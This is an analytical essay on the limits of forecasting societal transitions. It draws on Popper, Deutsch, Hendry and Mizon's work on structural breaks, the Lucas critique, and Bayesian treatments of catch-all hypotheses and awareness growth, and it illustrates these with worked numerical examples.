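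Deutsch thinks some predictions are still worth making even though future knowledge could overturn them. Even the orbit of Mars is not certain, because people could one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do so. But that would take extreme changes in human affairs, so it is reasonable to rely on the usual calculation. Climate forecasters, unlike forecasters of Mars's orbit for now, have to consider what people will know, because people already affect the atmosphere.

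Deutsch goes further than Popper, denying in a sentence quoted by Zender that a good explanation can yield even the *probability* of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. That doesn't follow, because we may be able to give odds that there will be a discovery without being able to describe it, although putting a number on "something not on my list" has its own difficulties. Deutsch does accept some probabilities, and told Walker that we can calculate the chance of an asteroid from the asteroid belt hitting the Earth in the next thousand years. By his own standard, that figure ought to be conditional on nobody learning to deflect asteroids, which he told Walker researchers are working on.

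### Content, existence, rate and effects

Popper's argument rules out forecasting what people will discover, at least where the discovery involves new concepts. It also rules out forecasting a discovery's effects on the world, to the extent that they depend on what is discovered. It doesn't rule out forecasting whether people will discover anything or solve a particular problem, or how fast discoveries will come.

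An outside observer who already has the knowledge a discoverer lacks can sometimes predict even the content of the discovery. A teacher who knows a theorem can predict that a gifted student will find the proof by Friday, and what the proof will be. A visitor to Japan in 1860 who knew British railways could have described much of what Japanese engineers would know thirty years later. These forecasts don't conflict with Popper's argument, because somebody already had the knowledge. But they do restrict the argument to the frontier, where nobody has it. The argument therefore applies to Britain's industrial transition, but not to those of the many countries that weren't at the frontier.

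MacIntyre's discussion of how people predict each other's choices implies a limit even on an observer who had knowledge that no human has. Someone watching me may be able to foresee a decision that I can't, but they can't foresee the decisions they have yet to make themselves. So they can't foresee my future either, to the extent that their decisions will affect it. Only an observer who never interferes escapes this limit, and human forecasters can't consult one.

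Existence is the easiest of the four to forecast. Mises Wire notes that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They could do this because they knew the problem, which was to send moving pictures over a distance. Forecasters have decent grounds for expecting success when they can state the problem, have reason to think a solution is physically possible, and know that many people are working on it.

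Deutsch would probably accept the first part of such a forecast and object to any date. Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* that seems to promise that people will overcome ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put a number of years on it, that was prophecy, and he shouldn't have put it that way. He could defend the claim that no known law of physics or biology requires people to age to death. Ruling out dates is too strict for forecasters, who can treat a date as uncertain and still learn from past attempts at similar problems.

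A more serious difficulty is that a forecast of this kind covers only problems that people can already state. In 1800, for example, nobody knew that parking would be a problem. It also gives little idea of what the solution will be like, which matters. "People will find a better source of power than coal" was a good forecast in 1865, but it would have been just as correct whether the new source was oil, which Britain largely had to import for most of the twentieth century, or something Britain had in plenty. As with replacing coal by energy, the forecast is safe because it leaves so much out.

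The pace of discovery may be regular even when its content is not. Suppose that a field produces major discoveries at random but at a steady average of $\lambda$ per year. The probability of at least one in the next $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

With two discoveries a decade, $\lambda$ is 0.2 per year, and over thirty years the exponent is 6, so the chance of no discovery is about one in 400. A forecaster who knew this rate could be nearly certain that the field would change but have no idea how. AI forecasts that extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon are similar, because they predict the length of tasks that models will be able to complete but not the methods that will make this possible.

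The obvious reply is Popper's distinction between laws and trends. A law holds wherever its conditions do, but a trend describes one period of history and can stop when the conditions behind it change. Knowledge is often one of those conditions. The number of discoveries per year depends on instruments, methods and how many people do research, and a discovery can change any of these. Before relying on a steady rate for thirty years, the forecaster needs to explain why it has been steady, and then has to watch for a discovery that undermines the explanation. Still, uncertainty about the rate is ordinary uncertainty about a number, and Popper's logic poses no special obstacle to forecasting it.

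The formula also counts major discoveries as if they were much alike. A forecaster in 1860 who correctly expected six major discoveries in energy over the next century could not have told from that number alone whether British coal was about to boom or disappear.

People usually want a forecast of a discovery's effects, which are the hardest thing to predict. Deutsch's forecaster of 1900 failed to predict them even after learning about nuclear power. The effects of a discovery depend on its content, on how people respond and on whatever else they discover in the meantime. But some of history may not depend on new knowledge, and a forecaster could do better at predicting that part.

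Deutsch told Walker that most past civilisations were static until something destroyed them. Someone halfway through an empire that would last 400 years could have predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, and they would have been right until the empire fell. If a society whose knowledge is growing survives, its future is hard to predict because new discoveries will keep changing it.

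McDonough defends a more ambitious version on behalf of Oswald Spengler, the German historian who thought that cultures grow, age and die like organisms. Popper's first step refers to human knowledge in general, but his second refers only to scientific knowledge. McDonough argues that this leaves room for another kind of knowledge, an intuitive grasp of a culture's character, and that scientific progress may alter history on the surface without changing the culture's fate. He gives the example of Mary, who ruins every relationship shortly before the wedding. A psychiatrist helps her understand why, but this knowledge doesn't change what she does. She meets someone new, sets a date, and a few days before the wedding gets on a bus and disappears for a week.

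The example shows that knowledge can fail to alter what people do, but it concerns one person with a long record of the same behaviour, and Popper had already excluded developments that knowledge doesn't affect. To use that exclusion, a forecaster has to know beforehand which developments knowledge won't affect. McDonough says he doesn't have to show that intuitive knowledge of a culture's destiny exists, only that Popper hasn't refuted it. That is enough to defend Spengler against a logical argument, but it gives a forecaster no reason to trust Spengler.

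Mises Wire suggests that even if nobody can know all the important developments to come, somebody might know one of them, perhaps the end of capitalism. A follower of Popper would presumably answer that some future discovery could always save capitalism. But the possibility that a discovery could prevent the predicted outcome doesn't make a forecast false or even improbable. The forecaster needs evidence about how easily new knowledge could do so.

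People who read a forecast can act to make it false, which is a milder form of the lamp's behaviour. Marx's forecast was easy to interfere with in this way because, as McDonough points out, publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a handbook for correcting them. Whether they used it that way is for historians to judge.

### The value of a life nobody has lived

Even if a forecaster could overcome these problems and correctly describe the facts of a society after a transition, people would still want to know whether it was a good place to live. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't answer that kind of question about some experiences before having them.

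Her argument concerns the standard way to make a decision under uncertainty. For each option, you multiply the value $u_i$ of every possible outcome by its probability $p_i$ and add up the results:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\,u_i$$

Paul's worry about forecasting concerns the values assigned to outcomes, whereas most others concern the probabilities or the list of outcomes. Somebody who has never tasted durian doesn't know what it tastes like, and so can't say how much they would value tasting it. Paul thinks the same is true of a more important choice, whether to have a first child. People who have never had a child can't know what having one will be like for them, and it may also change what they care about. She calls an experience transformative when it both teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way and changes your core preferences.

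The usual objection is that you can ask other people, since there are many parents and researchers have surveyed them at length. Paul replies that a survey measures how others felt on average, which may not be how you would feel, and that relying on it alone means giving up your own point of view in a very personal decision. Another answer is to treat $u_i$ as one more unknown and average over its possible values, which works if the survey or some other source provides a reasonable spread of them.

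Both answers are weaker for a society, because the first country to go through a transition has no predecessors to survey, though later ones do. A farmer in 1700 could not have consulted anyone who had lived in an industrial economy, while a farmer in 1900 could visit an industrial city or read letters from a cousin who had moved to one.

In other ways Paul's claim fits a society badly. Only the people in a society, not the society itself, can taste something or love their children. In Paul's cases, the person who chooses also finds out what the choice was like. But a transition can take generations, and then the people who judge it afterwards never knew the alternative. Residents who grew up in a car suburb may well have preferred it to the dense city of 1890, but they formed their preferences in the suburb. A city-dweller of 1890 couldn't learn from them whether the change was an improvement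 by the standards of the time.

People can also judge much of what they value about a society without having lived in it. A person in 1800 could have known that a later century would be better if fewer children died. Paul's argument applies to things people must experience before they can judge them, and there are likely to be more of these the more a transition changes daily life.

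## When the relations between variables change

A forecaster can have all the right variables and still be wrong if the numbers that link them change. In the 1890 transport forecast, the number that changed was $e$, which measures how strongly travel responds to income. Economists have studied this problem closely because they publish forecasts every quarter and soon learn how accurate they were. Their worst failures are runs of forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction, which bad luck alone would rarely produce.

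### Three kinds of unpredictability

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon explain these runs by separating three reasons why an outcome can be unpredictable. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014), they call the most familiar one intrinsic unpredictability, which is the randomness of a fair die. The forecaster knows the odds of every outcome, and nothing else they could learn beforehand would improve on those odds.

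Instance unpredictability comes from distributions with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are much more common than under a bell curve. A forecaster may know how often extremes occur but not when the next one will come or how big it will be. Such extremes seldom come in succession. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a draw at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000.

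Extrinsic unpredictability means that the distribution itself changes without warning. Location shifts, in which the average moves, usually harm forecasts most. The first outcome after the shift looks like an outlier, but the next ones cluster around the new average. During the 2008 financial crisis, investment managers complained of several events in succession that were many standard deviations from normal. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, explains that a location shift had occurred, so the managers were measuring the events against a distribution that no longer applied.

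Transitions bring very large location shifts. Hendry and Mizon point out that the average age at death has risen from around 40 to around 80 since the Middle Ages. A death at 80 today is an ordinary draw from a new distribution rather than an extreme draw from the medieval one.

Sometimes the yearly change in a variable is steadier than its level. In the richer countries, the average age at death has risen by about "a weekend a week" since around 1860, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. Extending that rate of change would have given far better forecasts than assuming the level would stay the same. But rates of change can shift too. Income per person grew by a fraction of one percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and now grows by about 2 percent a year in rich countries. This was a shift from one growth mode, or era of roughly steady growth,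 to another.

### Knowing what causes a shift

Each kind of unpredictability has its own information set, meaning the knowledge that would reduce it. Hendry and Mizon use $J$ for the standard forces in economists' models, which for the demand for money would be incomes, prices and interest rates. $L$ is whatever would help predict the timing of an extreme draw, and $K$ is whatever would explain a shift in the distribution, such as new laws, financial innovations or new technology.

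For a forecaster in 1890, $J$ included population, income and the capacity of a horse. $L$ might have included early reports of a horse disease like the one that crippled transport in North American cities in 1872. $K$ would have had to include how cheap and reliable motor vehicles would become.

As long as the distribution doesn't change, a forecaster who lacks part of $J$ makes larger errors, but they still average zero. After the distribution shifts, a forecaster who lacked $K$ makes errors that are biased in one direction.

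The facts in $K$ often become available only at about the time of the shift. Oil prices, for example, help to explain past inflation, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation, so adding them to a model may not improve its forecasts. A shift is much easier to model after it has happened. A statistician can add a variable equal to 0 before the shift and 1 after it, and the model will fit the whole record even if nobody knows what caused the shift. A historian could describe the decline of London's omnibus horses quite well in this way, but an equation fitted to data up to 1890 would contain no such variable.

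Hendry and Mizon mention surveys, internet searches and prediction markets as possible sources of warning about a shift, though none is certain to help in a given case. Economists can also learn from breaks that recur. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, describes a 1978 model of British consumer spending whose builders had added terms for changes in purchase tax to remove its forecasting errors. Those terms later predicted the effects of value added tax, including its doubling in 1979. Similarly, economists had to allow for the same shift in British money demand in the Second World War as in the First. Forecasters of a technological transition have few earlier cases to learn from, and each involved a different technology.

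### Why the best forecast becomes biased

The standard forecast in statistics is the conditional expectation, the average of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows. Among all forecasts from the same information, it has the smallest mean squared error, and its errors average zero. But the proof of these properties assumes that the outcome will come from the distribution the forecaster used.

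To see the assumption, write $E_t$ for an average taken over the distribution in force at time $t$, $I_t$ for the information set at that time, and $\mu_t$ for the mean. If the information says nothing about the next draw except what its mean has been, the forecaster can calculate

$$E_t[\,y_{t+1} \mid I_t\,] = \mu_t$$

but the outcome will average

$$E_{t+1}[\,y_{t+1} \mid I_t\,] = \mu_{t+1}.$$

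The bias is therefore $\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t$, which is zero only if the mean hasn't moved. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, a shorter account by Hendry and Mizon, recommends dating the variable, the information and the distribution in every expectation. Economists usually leave out the date of the distribution, which makes it easy to overlook the assumption that the distribution hasn't changed.

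Suppose a variable follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The best forecast is 2, its mean squared error is 1, and 95 percent of outcomes fall between 0.04 and 3.96. Now the mean moves to 5 without the forecaster knowing. The forecast of 2 is too low by 3 on average, and its mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, or $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The old interval contains only about 15 percent of outcomes instead of 95 percent, because its upper end is now just over one standard deviation below the mean. These errors can occur even if the forecaster analysed the past data perfectly.

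*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested forecasts for four regions through a break in 2020 and 2021. Across 28 forecasts, the intervals from a model that did not account for the break contained only 53.6 percent of the outcomes.

A location shift also undermines forecasts that people build in stages. These rely on the law of iterated expectations:

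$$E\big[\,E[\,y \mid z\,]\,\big] = E[\,y\,]$$

By the law of iterated expectations, you can forecast $y$ correctly by forecasting it for each possible value of $z$ and averaging those forecasts over the values that $z$ might take. Let $z$ be the value of something in ten years and $y$ its value in twenty, and suppose that $y$ averages $1 + 0.5z$. If $z$ has a mean of 2, the forecast of $y$ is 2. But if the mean of $z$ moves to 5 during the first decade, $y$ will average 3.5. The forecast is then too low by 1.5 because the forecaster averaged over the wrong distribution of $z$, even though the rule for the second decade was correct. Hendry and Mizon prove the general result that the law need not hold over time when distributions shift.

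A forecaster who suspects a shift can allow for it. If there is a 10 percent chance that the mean will move from 2 to 5, the best forecast is 2.3, and if that probability is right, errors will again average zero over many such cases. *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a blog post on Hendry and Mizon's VoxEU article, similarly argues that the problem is with models whose parameters and variances are fixed, and that lay readers might wrongly conclude that it invalidates the whole approach.

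The mathematics supports the reply, so the dispute is about whether anyone could know the 10 percent and the 5. Hendry and Mizon think it highly unlikely that anyone can write down a distribution covering all possible breaks, because there are "too many future unknown unknowns". They may be too pessimistic about recessions, which are frequent enough for economists to estimate how often they come and how deep they go. Their argument is much more convincing for transitions, where a forecaster would also need a catch-all probability for anything not on the list.

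### Rules that recover after a break

Hendry and Mizon's practical advice is to use forecasting rules that recover quickly once a break has happened. The simplest of these robust rules is to forecast that the next value will equal the last one. Here is how it compares with forecasting the old average in the example above, if each draw is independent and the forecaster looks one period ahead:

| Mean squared error | No break | First period after the break | Later periods |
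|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the old average | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast the last value | 2 | 11 | 2 |

When the mean is stable, the robust rule does worse because the last value contains a random error. It also fails to predict a break in the mean, but it does better afterwards, when the last value already reflects the new mean.

Many economic models behave more like the first row because their builders assume that the economy returns to an equilibrium. After a shift, the forecasts keep returning to an equilibrium that no longer exists. Hendry shows this with COMPASS, a Bank of England model. When Bank economists later ran it on the recession that began in 2008, it forecast rising growth while output was falling sharply. Hendry and Mizon (2012) report that almost none of the structural models used by central banks and other agencies forecast the crisis.

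Hendry and Mizon tested a robust rule on Japanese exports between July 2008 and June 2011. They put the worst of the fall at more than 70 percent year on year, but they measured it in logarithms, and in ordinary percentages it was a fall of about half. Let $y_t$ be the change in the logarithm of exports over the year to month $t$. They fitted a conventional rule to data from January 2000 to June 2008:

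$$\hat{y}_t = 0.68\,y_{t-1} + 0.26\,y_{t-3}$$

(It also had two terms for unusual single months, which don't affect the forecasts.) The robust rule adds most of the latest monthly change to the latest value:

$$\tilde{y}_t = y_{t-1} + 0.95\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2})$$

Suppose the last three values were 0, −0.10 and −0.20, so exports are falling faster each month. The conventional rule gives −0.136, a partial recovery, and the robust rule gives −0.295, a further fall.

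Over the three years, the root mean squared error was 0.124 for the conventional rule and 0.098 for the robust rule, about a fifth lower. The conventional forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. The robust forecasts avoided this but overshot at the turning points. In the calmer years before 2008, the robust rule's typical error had been nearly twice the conventional rule's, 0.0755 against 0.039. Hendry and Mizon chose this one series as an illustration, so the size of the gain may differ in other cases.

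How well a method recovers from a shift depends on how it uses old data. *SynForecast* (2026) inserted a shift of three standard deviations, the same size as in the example above, at different points in artificial monthly series of 144 observations. A method that repeats last year's values was unaffected unless the shift fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the last 18 months of data did badly when the shift fell within those months, and was almost unaffected by earlier shifts.

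These results concern forecasts made after a break. Every Japanese forecast looked one month ahead, so the forecaster could use each new observation to correct the next forecast. Someone in 1890 forecasting 1920 had to make a single forecast before the break, with no later observations to correct it. The middle column of the table shows that forecaster's error, which is 10 using the old average and 11 using the last value, however far ahead they look.

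A robust rule can produce large errors when used to forecast far ahead. If the forecaster applied the Japanese rule repeatedly to the three values above, without new data, the last monthly change would add about sixteen times its own size to the forecast over 36 months. The forecast would be −1.8, meaning exports would be falling by more than 80 percent a year. Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen found a milder version of this problem in Norges Bank's forecasting model, in a study that Hendry describes. Over a span of twelve quarters, a rule like the robust one did worst of the methods they compared. When they divided the same period into three spans of four quarters, so that the rule received new data more often, it ranked first more often than any other method.

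A correction that has improved forecasts can later make them worse. In simulations for *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correcting an average of several forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 27 percent over a whole record that included a break. But when the break made the simulated processes less persistent, the same correction raised the error after the break by 11 percent.

### Moving averages and changed responses

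Hendry's paper of 2000 asks which changes cause forecasts to fail. It splits the error of a standard economic model into eight parts, including changes in averages, changes in responses, poor estimates and bad data. Its conclusion is that shifts in averages do most of the damage and that changed responses do surprisingly little. A model with one variable shows why:

$$y_{t+1} = \mu + \pi\,(y_t - \mu) + \text{random error}$$

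Here $\mu$ is the long-run average, and the response $\pi$ is the fraction of today's departure from the average that remains tomorrow. If $\mu$ moves to $\mu^*$ and the forecaster doesn't notice, each one-period-ahead forecast has a bias of $(1-\pi)(\mu^* - \mu)$. With $\pi = 0.5$ and a move from 2 to 5, the bias is 1.5 every period. If $\pi$ changes to $\pi^*$ instead, the change causes an error of $(\pi^* - \pi)(y_t - \mu)$. Since $y_t$ is above its average about as often and as far as it is below, these errors cancel over time.

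Changed responses are also hard to detect. Hendry simulated an economy of two variables over 120 periods and reversed the sign of three of its four responses halfway through. Standard tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time, even when he specified when it occurred. A model fitted to all 120 periods mixed the two halves and estimated some responses with the wrong sign, so it would have been a bad guide to policy even though it appeared to work.

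Conversely, very different changes can look alike. In VoxEU, Hendry and Mizon show that several combinations of changed parameters can produce almost the same V-shaped slump. People living through such a slump can't tell which relation has changed until long afterwards.

Hendry's result is persuasive for quarterly forecasts, but it depends on variables staying near their old averages, and a transition moves them far from those averages. At the income of 1890, the rule for rides, $300 \times (y/y_0)^e$, gives 300 per person whatever $e$ is, so a change in $e$ would have gone unnoticed. If income quadruples, values of $e$ from 0.5 to 1.5 give 600 to 2,400 rides per person. A response that hardly matters today can therefore determine the average later. Hendry allows for this when he says that changed responses might cause failure by shifting the averages, but the possibility deserves more weight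 in a thirty-year forecast than in a three-year one.

Choosing the model that best fits past data tends to favour variables that have only temporarily moved together, as *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds in simulations and in German electricity prices.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect the relations between variables to change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he argued that the relations in an economic model summarize how people make decisions, and that those decisions depend partly on what people expect. If a government changes its policy, people who understand the change will expect different things and act differently. The old relations will then fail just when the government is using them to predict the policy's effect.

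His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected. While firms expect 2 percent inflation, they will produce more in years when it reaches 4 percent, and a statistician will find a stable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent, firms will come to expect it, and the extra output will vanish.

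The effect can be large. Economists had estimated how much an investment tax credit would increase equipment purchases, treating the credit as permanent. Lucas pointed out that governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms have reason to hurry their purchases before the credit ends. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one, he calculated an increase about 4.5 times as large as the estimate for a permanent credit, though he thought a more realistic model of delays would reduce this somewhat.

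Lucas's remedy was to start from people's tastes and the available technology, work out what people would choose under the old policy and the new one, and derive the relations between variables from those choices. Economists often call the quantities that describe tastes and technology "deep parameters" because they expect a change of policy not to affect them.

Hendry doubts that Lucas's critique explains many failed forecasts. He argues that sensible people who can't foresee shifts may themselves use robust rules, such as expecting the latest rate of change to continue, and that they needn't change such a rule when policy changes. He also cites a survey that found little evidence of the critique in practice. Hendry and Lucas disagree less about forecasting than it seems, because Lucas thought his conclusion only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. He was concerned with policies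 and longer periods, where he expected "large, unpredictable errors" from ignoring how people adapt.

The remedy could have helped a forecaster in 1890. Suppose that residents will spend up to an hour travelling each way and want as much space as they can afford. These are tastes, and the speed and cost of vehicles are technology. The forecaster could derive the demand for travel from these facts instead of assuming a fixed value of $e$. If they heard of a much faster vehicle, they could have worked out how much more land would come within reach, and perhaps that people would move outwards. But they couldn't have used the model to find the vehicle's speed or price. An economist can work out how people will respond to a change in tax policy by keeping technology fixed, but in a transition the technology itself changes.

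Tastes may not stay stable either, if people who grow up after a transition learn to want different things. *What Needs Re-thinking in Macroeconomics?* questions the emphasis on deep parameters, partly because of sudden changes, and *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) finds it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers think their own models escape his argument. Lucas himself was fairly careful about claiming stability. One parameter in his model of the Phillips curve depends on how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He expected it to be stable among economies "at a similar level of development", and an economy after a transition would not be at a similar level to the same economy before it.

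Lucas suggested only that changes in technology probably resemble a random walk, in which a parameter moves by a small, unpredictable amount each period. The uncertainty then grows with the square root of time, without limit, so a model can forecast well for a few quarters but be useless for the long run. If $e$ had started at 1 and drifted with a standard deviation of 0.1 a year, its standard deviation after thirty years would have been about 0.55. One standard deviation either side of 1 is a range of roughly 0.45 to 1.55, which is almost the same as the range the forecaster of 1890 had already tried, and every value in it produces a forecast of horses.

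## Probabilities for possibilities nobody has thought of

No value of $e$ describes a car suburb, so an obvious precaution for the forecaster of 1890 is to set aside some probability for possibilities missing from the list. But it's hard to know how much to set aside, how evidence should change that amount, and how to adjust the probabilities of the listed possibilities when somebody thinks of a missing one.

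### Updating an incomplete list

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and their standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. Someone who learns $E$ replaces the probability of each hypothesis $H$ with its probability given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H)$ starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. The problem is worse for a possibility that was never on the list, because it has no starting value at all. Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* distinguishes the two cases. For example, a traveller who had never considered that giant pandas might exist may find them perfectly plausible after coming across one, because they hadn't judged them impossible.

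The rule can also make things worse. Suppose the forecaster's list for 1920 has two entries, a city strung out along its tram and railway lines (probability 0.6) and a denser city (0.4). Around 1910 the forecaster sees thousands of new houses going up miles from any line. Say the probability of this was 0.001 if the city was following its lines and 0.0001 if it was getting denser. Conditionalisation then gives

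$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.001}{0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.94$$

for the city on its lines. An observation that ought to cast doubt on both entries has made the forecaster nearly certain of one of them.

The denominator, $P(E)$, was only 0.00064. That was a warning about the list, but it doesn't show in the answer because the calculation divides by $P(E)$. Distrusting the list whenever $P(E)$ is small wouldn't help much, since almost any detailed observation is improbable (the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards, for instance). A low $P(E)$ counts against the list only if a possibility not on the list would have made the observation more likely.

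### The catch-all

The natural repair is to add one more entry, "something not on my list", with a probability of its own. This is the catch-all. If it gets 0.1, the other two might shrink to 0.54 and 0.36. To update on the new houses, the forecaster now needs a probability for those houses *given that something unspecified is going on*. Call it $x$. The catch-all's new probability is

$$\frac{0.1\,x}{0.1\,x + 0.000576}$$

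which is about 99 percent if $x$ is 0.5, 15 percent if it is 0.001 and 2 percent if it is 0.0001.

This is the main difficulty with the catch-all, and missing data isn't the cause. The catch-all includes everything the forecaster hasn't thought of. That covers the car suburb, which would make the houses likely, and any number of developments that would make them no likelier than before. The right $x$ is an average over all of these, weighted by their probabilities, but the forecaster can't name them and so can't weight them.

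The odds between the two listed cities are 15 to 1 after the houses appear, whatever the catch-all predicts, so a scientist who only wants to know which of two theories is doing better doesn't need $x$. But a forecaster needs it to work out the probability that the city of 1920 will follow its tram lines.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is even well defined. It is what remains after subtracting the listed possibilities from the set of all possibilities, and a person who can't articulate some possibilities doesn't seem to have access to the whole set. Their later book, *Beyond Uncertainty*, distinguishes an objective catch-all, which covers every other way the world might be, from a subjective one, which covers only what a person suspects they have left out. The subjective version seems to be all that a forecaster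 needs, and it avoids the worry about the set of all possibilities, but it doesn't supply a value for $x$.

One way to set the catch-all's probability is to look at how often people in similar positions have turned out to be missing something. Steele and Stefánsson report that the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base it on a person's past experience of limited awareness.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a history of such experience in science. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of the day supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. Heredity is one of his main cases. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in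 the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin never conceived of the idea that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

This is a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but it doesn't establish what that probability should be. We can't calculate a rate from a collection of missed theories, because nobody has counted the occasions when scientists thought of everything that mattered. A missed theory can also be harmless. Astronomers used Newton's mechanics to predict eclipses very well long before anyone thought of general relativity. The forecaster of 1890, however, missed the very thing people would have wanted to know about.

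Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect gaps in their awareness in novel or complex situations, and they give radical technological change as a prime example. When scientists first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, most people couldn't foresee pocket computers with access to nearly all human knowledge. If they are right, a probability for unforeseen possibilities based on a record from quiet times will be too low for a transition.

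### Making room on the list

Suppose somebody does think of the car suburb, a possibility they hadn't considered before. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Conditionalisation doesn't cover it, because the person has added a proposition to their list rather than learned that one already on it is true.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. The newcomer takes some probability, and the old entries shrink in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

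$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the probability after awareness grows. If the car suburb gets 0.25, the old entries share the remaining 0.75, so 0.6 becomes 0.45 and 0.4 becomes 0.30. The ratio is 1.5 before and after. In ordinary updating, a person rules something out and scales up what is left. Here they run the same operation backwards, and someone who later ruled out the car suburb would return to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't fix the 0.25.

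Thinking of a new possibility should often change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their being warm friends. The car suburb is similar. We take it seriously because travel may become fast and cheap, which is also a reason to doubt that the city will get denser, so more of the 0.25 should probably come out of the 0.4.

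Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a more damaging pair of examples. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then you realise there might be another tenant. If you assign 0.2 to that person being the singer, the sensible probabilities for the landlord and Bob are 0.4 each. The probability that a tenant is singing therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

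The other example is a fair coin whose tails side, you believe, always shows a lion. You give heads 0.5 and tails, and therefore the lion, 0.5. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side, and you give that 0.2. You would keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and lower the lion to 0.3, rather than raise tails to 0.6.

Your starting probabilities had the same structure in both cases, and the new possibility had the same logical relations to the old ones. Yet you should still treat the landlord and Bob as equally likely, and no longer treat heads and the lion as equally likely. No rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations can give both answers.

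The car suburb's probability could also come from one entry or both, depending on how the forecaster described the possibility given 0.6. If it was "a city along its lines", the suburb is a rival to both entries and might take some probability from each. If it was "a city that spreads outwards", the suburb is one way of spreading, and like Stonehenge it could take its whole 0.25 from that entry, leaving the denser city at 0.4. In 1890 these descriptions would have seemed interchangeable, since a city could hardly spread except along its lines.

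In an early draft, Steele and Stefánsson had restricted the rule so that it kept the ratio of two old possibilities only where the new one was irrelevant to the comparison between them. One way for it to be irrelevant was for both old possibilities to be incompatible with it. But heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so this version gives heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, even though the coin is fair. In response to Mahtani, they added the condition that each of the two old possibilities must also keep its old probability on the supposition that things are as you previously took them to be. The lion fails this test, because on the supposition that the coin shows either heads or a lion, its probability is now 0.3 out of 0.8, or 0.375, instead of 0.5.

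That handles the coin example, but they acknowledge a drawback. Once both conditions hold, the unchanged ratio follows logically, so the restricted rule identifies cases where old ratios stay the same but is no longer a guide to revising beliefs. A forecaster has to decide how the car suburb bears on the older possibilities before knowing whether the rule applies.

Joe Roussos has proposed that forecasters first extend their beliefs to a new possibility and then revise their old beliefs in a separate stage. In one version, reverse Bayesianism governs the first stage. The forecaster goes to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, then reflects that fast travel makes density less attractive and moves to perhaps 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Steele and Stefánsson reject this version because, they argue, nothing happens between the stages to justify the second move. That objection seems too quick, since people do change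 their minds by thinking. Mahtani points out that a philosopher can see how three familiar propositions are related and rationally revise her confidence in them without new evidence, which Mahtani regards as a general challenge for Bayesians. Still, the two stages don't help the forecaster choose the final numbers.

Chloé de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism instead. On her view, the new possibility was already inside the catch-all, and becoming aware of it only divides the catch-all more finely. Without any special rule, someone who began with 0.45, 0.30 and a catch-all of 0.25 could give 0.20 of that 0.25 to the car suburb, keep 0.05 for whatever else is missing, and leave the first two unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson accept that keeping a catch-all can be wise, but not that rationality requires everyone to have one. For forecasting, the objection about $x$ is more pressing. De Canson's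 defence shows that awareness growth needn't break the rules of probability, but a forecaster who adopts it still doesn't know what evidence to expect if the catch-all is true.

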